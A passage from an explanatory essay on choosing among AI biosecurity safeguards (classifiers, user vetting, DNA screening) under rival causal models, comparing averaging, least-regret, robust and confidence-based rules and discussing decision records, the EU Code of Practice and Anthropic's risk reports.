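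1. The analyst and the decision-makers list their goals, the available options, the uncertainties and the models that connect them.
2. The analyst calculates how each option performs in many possible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is.
3. The analyst searches the results for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. The decision-makers compare the options' weaknesses, change the options or add new ones, and repeat the test.

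Suppose the funder considers a safeguard to have failed if its regret exceeds 40 units. The analyst varies which causal model is right, what share of dangerous experts respond to vetting by switching to another AI system, and how well DNA screening copes with redesigned sequences. The share who switch ranges from none to half, and C's figure under the expert-acceleration model ranges from 15 to 40.

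- A fails under the expert-acceleration model unless at least 29 per cent of experts switch.
- B fails in every future in which the novice-uplift model is right.
- C fails only if its figure under the expert-acceleration model is below 30 and few experts switch. Even at a figure of 15, it does not fail once about 21 per cent of them do.

Now that the funder knows what to fix, it could spend part of C's budget on keeping the sequence databases up to date. If C then prevented 40 units under the novice-uplift model and at least 30 under the expert-acceleration model, it would not fail in any of the futures tested. The funder can leave probabilities until the end, and use them to judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

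*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) used the method to test 78 plans for lifting COVID-19 restrictions. Some plans that seemed sensible led to both unnecessary deaths and unnecessary days of restrictions. Plans with fixed case thresholds for reopening tended to do worse than plans whose thresholds changed over time. The funder's equivalent might be to start with C and add B if evidence of harm by experts grows.

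The method still requires judgement. The analyst chooses the models and the range of each uncertainty, and the funder chooses what counts as failure. If the limit were 25 units of regret instead of 40, C would fail under the expert-acceleration model whenever few experts switched, even with perfect databases.

### Far-fetched models and unchosen options

The worst-case and regret criteria don't weight models by plausibility, so one implausible model in the set can determine the result. The table adds a third model to the original two.

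| Added model | A | B | C | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | C | C |
| Screening has no effect | 5 | 20 | 0 | B | C |
| Only classifiers work, and they prevent enormous harm | 200 | 0 | 0 | A | A |

Adding the second model changes the worst-case choice because C prevents nothing under that model. Adding the third changes both the worst-case choice and the choice based on averaging. Averaging is less sensitive to the third model, however. If that model has a weight of 1 per cent and the novice-uplift model has 60 per cent of the rest, C still leads A by 42.6 units to 41.6.

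Defenders of the robust criteria can answer that the analyst should exclude models that fall below a stated level of plausibility. This brings probabilities back in a rough form, because the funder must judge whether a model is plausible enough to include, but that is easier than deciding whether its weight is 0.3 or 0.5. The analyst should apply the test before calculating the results, so that nobody can remove a model because they dislike its result. However, excluding a model treats it as impossible, and a catastrophe could come from a pathway that most people considered far-fetched.

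Another problem with regret is that it depends on options the funder doesn't buy. Suppose someone adds safeguard D, which prevents nothing under the novice-uplift model and 110 units under the expert-acceleration model.

| Safeguard | Regret, novice-uplift model | Regret, expert-acceleration model | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 15 | 70 | 70 |
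| D | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The choice moves from C to B, although B and C haven't changed and the funder doesn't buy D. Someone who wanted the funder to buy B could get this result by proposing D. The other two criteria avoid this problem because C still has the best worst case and still meets a minimum of 30.

One reply is that D shows a funder could do much more against experts than anyone had thought, so C now falls further short of what is possible. This holds only if the funder could buy D at the stated price and D would work as claimed. An analyst can reduce the problem by checking that every option is feasible and then repeating the calculation without each unchosen option in turn. If the winner changes, the funder should know which option caused it. Regret is at least less fragile than adding up ranks, because a slightly worse copy of an existing safeguard is never the best under any model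 and so leaves the other safeguards' regret unchanged.

### Letting the stakes set the range of models

Averaging uses a single set of weights, while the worst-case criterion protects against every model in the set. Brian Hill's confidence approach, a decision theory, falls between the two by requiring a broader range of models when more is at stake. The decision-maker arranges the estimates in nested sets, from a single best estimate to a wide range. A wider range is less precise but deserves more confidence. The decision-maker then rates the decision's importance, sets the level of confidence this requires, and uses the narrowest range that provides it.

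Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe an insurance company that asked for help pricing hurricane damage. Insurers can buy a weighted average of 13 hurricane models from a modelling firm, but the average hides how far the models disagree. The weights depend on how well each model reproduces past hurricanes, and the record for the US Atlantic coast has only about 300 storms. Statisticians also disagree about how to score the models. Some insurers distrust the average and inflate it, but they have no principled way to decide by how much.

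The philosophers illustrate their alternative with an invented contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Holding the capital costs the insurer $5,000, so the minimum price is $5,000 plus the expected payment. Ten models put the chance of a strike between 0.61 and 0.92 per cent. The insurer starts with the best-scoring model and adds the others in order of score, which widens the range. It treats the decision as moderately important, which requires the range from the five best models, 0.68 to 0.76 per cent, and prices the contract at the top of that range. The table also shows their method applied to less and more important decisions.

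| Method | Chance of a strike used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |
| Confidence approach, low stakes | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Confidence approach, moderately high stakes | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Confidence approach, very high stakes | 0.91% | $5,910 |

The insurer charges more than the average implies when the stakes are moderately high, but much less than it would if it doubled the average. None of the ten models supports a chance as high as 1.44 per cent.

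The funder could apply the same approach to p. Suppose its best estimate is 0.3, and it is more confident that p lies within wider ranges around that estimate. For each range, it calculates the lowest average each safeguard could have for any p in that range, then chooses the safeguard whose lowest average is highest.

| Stakes | Range for p | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 25 | 52 | 41.5 | B |
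| Moderate | 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 46 | 41 | B |
| High | 0.1 to 0.6 | 15 | 34 | 40.5 | C |
| Very high | 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | C |

When stakes are low, the method amounts to averaging across models, and when they are very high, it amounts to choosing the safeguard with the best worst case. A funder deciding on a small pilot could therefore buy B while one committing its whole budget buys C, even if they agree about who the dangerous actors are. The method also partly addresses the problem of far-fetched models, since they affect only the highest-stakes decisions.

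Misuse is harder than hurricanes because there are no past catastrophes to score the models against. Roussos and colleagues allow experts to pick the best model by judgement. If nobody can do so and no statistical method is defensible, they advise using the full range of the models' results and treating even that range with low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then require a range wider than any of the models supports, and the funder might find no safeguard that does well throughout it. If experts can supply a best estimate and plausible ranges for p, the funder should settle these and the required level of confidence before calculating the rankings. In the example, widening the range from 0.2–0.4 to 0.1–0.6 moves the whole budget from B to C.

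## What to do when the models name different top safeguards

At p = 0.3, Bayesian model averaging selects B (vetted access) and the least-regret rule selects C (DNA screening), while anyone sure of the novice-uplift model would buy A (classifiers and refusals). The funder could argue about which method is right, but four easier questions may settle the purchase first:

1. Do the advisers disagree about the causal model, or about cost, scope or the harm they are counting?
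2. Would the weights that people can defend lead to different purchases?
3. Does the funder have to choose a single safeguard?
4. Is it worth paying or waiting to find out which model is right?

If the funder must still choose one safeguard after getting these answers, it needs a rule for choosing and someone accountable for the weight given to each model.

### What the advisers disagree about

When one adviser recommends A and another recommends B, the funder can ask each to fill in both columns of the table. If their figures roughly match, their dispute is about structure, meaning which column applies. If their figures differ within a column, they disagree about something else, which may be easier to resolve.

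The advisers may disagree about cost. If B costs twice as much as the others and its effect is proportional to spending, the same money buys 5 units under the novice-uplift model and 35 under the expert-acceleration model. C then ranks first under the expert-acceleration model, and B doesn't lead at any value of p. The advisers should get a better estimate of B's cost before they argue about attackers.

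The two advisers may also be counting different harms. Suppose both put p at 0.8, but the first counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths and the second counts only disasters that kill tens of millions. If all of the expert harm but only a tenth of the novice harm comes from these larger disasters, the second adviser's novice column shrinks to 6, 1 and 4.5. The first adviser gets an average of 50 for A and 44 for C, and recommends A. The second gets 6.8 for A, 14.8 for B and 11.6 for C, and recommends B. They agree about who the attackers are, so the funder only has to decide which disasters it wants to prevent.

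Scope can cause the same confusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes between the risk its systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. An adviser who counts only the added risk will rate user vetting by one company low, because its competitors may offer the same help. Another adviser will rate vetting much higher if they imagine the whole industry doing it.

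The funder should also check that the models are competing explanations, so that only one can be right. If both pathways are real, the funder should add the columns instead, which ranks C first.

### Whether the weights change the purchase

A dispute about p affects which safeguard the funder should buy only if defensible values of p lie on both sides of a threshold weight, which is 0.46 or 0.67 in the original table. If they all lie between 0.2 and 0.4, for instance, the funder should buy B.

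In the earlier examples, different readings of the laboratory trial with novices moved p from 0.5 to values between 0.29 and 0.47, so B is the better choice under some readings and C under others. Buying C instead of B loses about 11 units on average if p is 0.29, while buying B instead of C loses about half a unit if p is 0.47. A funder who can't choose between these readings therefore has good reason to buy B.

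If the range spans both thresholds, the funder has to look for another way out.

### Splitting the budget

RAND's layered strategy recommends every measure on its list, but a funder with a fixed budget can follow that advice only by buying less of each. Suppose the funder splits its money equally between A and B, and half the money buys half the effect. The split then removes 30 + 5 = 35 units under the novice-uplift model and 5 + 35 = 40 under the expert-acceleration model. C removes 45 under the first model and 40 under the second, so the split is worse under the first and equal under the second.

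The result changes if the first part of the money achieves most of the effect, for example by closing the largest gaps. If half the money buys 75 per cent of each effect, the split removes 45 + 7.5 = 52.5 units under one model and 7.5 + 52.5 = 60 under the other. The split then beats C under both models, so the funder can rule out funding C alone without knowing p. This holds whenever half the money buys more than about 64 per cent of each effect.

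All these sums add the effects together, which assumes that no two safeguards would stop the same attack. In practice, someone who gives up because a classifier blocks their questions never places the DNA order that screening would have caught. To allow for overlap, suppose that AI adds 100 units of harm under each model, and that each safeguard removes its usual share of the harm the others leave. The table compares the two assumptions for several ways of dividing the money, assuming that a third of the money buys 60 per cent of a safeguard's full effect.

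| Purchase | Novice-uplift, effects add | Expert-acceleration, effects add | Novice-uplift, with overlap | Expert-acceleration, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 45 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Half A, half B | 52.5 | 60 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| Half A, half C | 78.8 | 37.5 | 63.6 | 35.3 |
| Half B, half C | 41.3 | 82.5 | 38.7 | 66.8 |
| A third of each | 69 | 72 | 56.1 | 58.6 |

Overlap reduces the effect of the split between A and B by only three or four units, because the two safeguards mostly stop different people. It reduces the effect of the split between A and C by about 15 units under the novice-uplift model, where both work mainly on novices. Even if A and B overlapped completely, so that only the larger effect counted, their split would remove 45 or 52.5 units, which is as many as C removes under the novice-uplift model and more than C removes under the expert-acceleration model.

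Under both models, the three-way split does better than the split between A and B. With overlap, it has the highest average of any purchase considered here when p is between about 0.32 and 0.76. Advisers whose estimates of p range from 0.4 to 0.7 would have recommended three different single safeguards, but they can all accept this split.

However, some safeguards do little until they are nearly complete. Staff and identity checks for a vetting programme cost money before the first applicant arrives. Screening at half the DNA suppliers may stop far fewer than half the attackers, because a customer refused by one supplier can order from another. If half the money buys only 30 per cent of each effect, the split between A and B removes 21 or 24 units.

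The funder therefore needs to know what each safeguard would achieve at several levels of spending. RAND and the organisation Helena began work of this kind in May 2026, when they brought together 15 experts to turn a list of biological safeguards into implementation plans, with the resources, measures of success, dependencies and trade-offs for each.

### Paying to learn which model is right

If the funder can't split the money, it may be able to reduce its uncertainty through research. That research is worth at most the gain from knowing the true model before buying. At p = 0.5, a funder who will learn the true model has an even chance of buying A and removing 60 units or buying B and removing 70, for an average of 65. Without that knowledge, its best choice is C, which removes an average of 42.5. Knowing the true model is therefore worth 22.5 units a year.

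| p | Best purchase without the answer | Average harm removed | Average with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B | 52 | 67 | 15 |
| 0.5 | C | 42.5 | 65 | 22.5 |
| 0.8 | A | 50 | 62 | 12 |

The answer is worth most, about 23 units, at the threshold of 0.46. It is worth less if the funder can buy a good mixture. If the overlapping splits in the earlier table are also available, the value at p = 0.5 drops to about 9.5 units, because the three-way split already works fairly well under both models.

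Real research gives an uncertain answer, so it is worth less than a certain one. In the invented trial with novices from the section on weights, a null result has a probability of 0.3 under the novice-uplift model and 0.6 under the expert-acceleration model. Starting from p = 0.5, the chance of a null result is 45 per cent. After a null result, the funder buys B and removes 50 units on average. Otherwise it buys C and removes 43.2. The overall average is 46.25, so the trial is worth 3.75 units a year, a sixth of the value of a certain answer. A trial as small as the real one, with AI systems that may be too old, is worth less than half a unit, because its most likely result leaves the choice unchanged.

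A study is useful only if the two causal models predict different results and some result would change which safeguard to buy. Tests that AI systems have outgrown don't meet this requirement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had less confidence than before in an assessment of an unreleased AI model because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Good evidence about experts is also slow to collect. In its outside assessment of the tests on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR says they depend on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for expert-level biological help that MCNAIR knew of was the RNA design task, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026.

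Waiting for an answer also means going without protection, and that time can't be recovered. The next table compares three plans over ten years, assuming that p = 0.5 and research takes two years.

| Plan | Research gives a certain answer | Research is the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Buy C now and keep it for ten years | 425 | 425 |
| Buy nothing for two years, then the best safeguard | 520 | 370 |
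| Buy C for two years, then the best safeguard | 605 | 455 |

The last plan is the best in both columns, so a funder who can change course should act now and keep learning. Waiting makes sense only if the first purchase would lock the funder in and the research is good. Under a ten-year commitment, research that was certain to give the right answer would justify a delay of up to about three and a half years, but the invented trial would justify only about ten months.

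A long contract can also have advantages. Suppose a ten-year contract makes C 20 per cent more effective, perhaps because suppliers invest in better databases, so that it removes 510 units. The funder should still prefer the flexible plan if it expects a certain answer, because that plan then removes 605 units. If it expects only the invented trial, the flexible plan removes 455 units and the funder should sign the contract. These sums also assume that switching is free and that the answer stays true for all ten years. If AI systems are changing quickly, a finding about this year's novices may be out of date before the funder has used it.

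Releasing a biologically capable open-weight AI model can't be reversed, so it needs much stronger evidence than a two-year grant for classifiers does.

### Choosing a rule

If the funder still has to choose one safeguard, averaging across the models has the advantage of using all the evidence. If the weights are right on average, a funder that makes many such choices can expect to prevent more harm by averaging than by any other rule.

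Nobody can check the weights without a record of AI-enabled catastrophes, and the arithmetic is the same whether p comes from careful study or a guess.

Choosing the safeguard with the least regret, which favours C, avoids this problem because it uses no weights. It suits an organisation that will choose once and would find a large, avoidable failure hard to defend. But under this rule, evidence about p can't change the choice unless it rules a model out completely, so a trial that moved p from 0.5 to 0.05 would have no effect on the purchase.

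A third approach is for analysts to publish the thresholds and let an authority that is accountable for the result, such as a minister, a regulator or a charity's board, set the weights. Choosing p takes judgement as well as evidence. The people who bear the risk have a claim to a say in that judgement, and analysts have no special right to make it for them.

However, an accountable official may still know less about attackers than the advisers do, and may choose whatever weight supports the cheapest or most popular safeguard. Voters are also unlikely to punish a bad choice if catastrophes are so rare that none happens while the official is in office.

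An authority may also not use its powers. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request a review of the August report.

Outside review can expose weak arguments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that deals with automated research. After seeing some unpublished material, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR did not review the biological sections, but a reviewer could examine a value of p in the same way if the developer wrote down where it came from.

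An authority that sets p still needs a rule for using it. Averaging is probably the best rule when the authority can defend a fairly narrow range, because the published thresholds let outsiders see how much depends on its judgement. Least regret is more reasonable when the authority can't narrow the range at all. In that case, the authority should say that it is setting aside the evidence about p, and explain why.

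### The decision record

Whichever rule the funder uses, it should record its choice so that other people can reconstruct it. Suppose three advisers put p at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the funder's board adopts 0.5, and partial safeguards achieve too little for a split to work. The record could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model set | Novice-uplift and expert-acceleration. The analyst also considered attackers who use open-weight or stolen AI models, but left them out because they would only increase C's lead. |
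| Separate rankings | Novice-uplift: A 60, C 45, B 10. Expert-acceleration: B 70, C 40, A 10. |
| Weights and their source | p = 0.5, adopted by the board from estimates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with each adviser's reasons attached. |
| Thresholds | B leads below 0.46 and A leads above 0.67. |
| Choice | C for two years, by averaging. C also has the least regret. |
| What would change the choice | A value of p outside 0.46–0.67, a figure for C below 35 under the expert-acceleration model, or evidence that half the money buys more than 64 per cent of A and B. |

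The record shows that one adviser's estimate, 0.4, would have led to B. It also gives the funder a reason to monitor how well screening works on redesigned sequences, because B would rank first at p = 0.5 if C's figure under the expert-acceleration model fell from 40 to below 35.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers for some of this information. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

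The safety and security chapter, available in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, who commit to developing scenarios for each major risk and modelling it with methods that are at least state of the art. The chapter defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk could materialise, which is close to building a causal model. Its descriptions of weapons and cyberattack risks both include lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and greater impact from their actions, so a developer has to consider both of the funder's models.

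The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It adds a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe its assumptions about how people will use the AI model, and list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, it must update the report. It must also keep track of its key risk management decisions.

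This covers the set of causal models and what would change the choice of safeguard. The chapter doesn't require developers to compare rival causal models, weight them, or rank safeguards under each. It is mainly for deciding whether a developer may proceed with an AI model, and a developer can justify proceeding without explaining why it put more effort into one safeguard than another. A developer could choose to add separate rankings, weights and thresholds to the same report.

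Anthropic's February report comes closer to separate rankings. One entry in its summary covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible, and the safeguards it listed were classifiers, vetting of users who are exempt from them, and protection against theft of the AI model. Another entry covers better-resourced teams, including teams backed by experts, who make new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic rated this risk low but with substantial uncertainty. It listed only continued monitoring of what its AI models could do, because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help such teams make new weapons.

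The summary includes both causal models and a separate assessment of each, but it doesn't specify the point at which effort should shift from one to the other. Specifying that point would soon have been useful, because by June Anthropic said its judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

The August report revealed that one of the safeguards had also covered less than it seemed to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Such a gap would lower the funder's figure for A. At p = 0.8, A leads C by six units, and it loses that lead if its figure under the novice-uplift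 model falls from 60 to below 52.5. A funder who had bought A and recorded 52.5 as the threshold would know to recalculate as soon as the gap became known.
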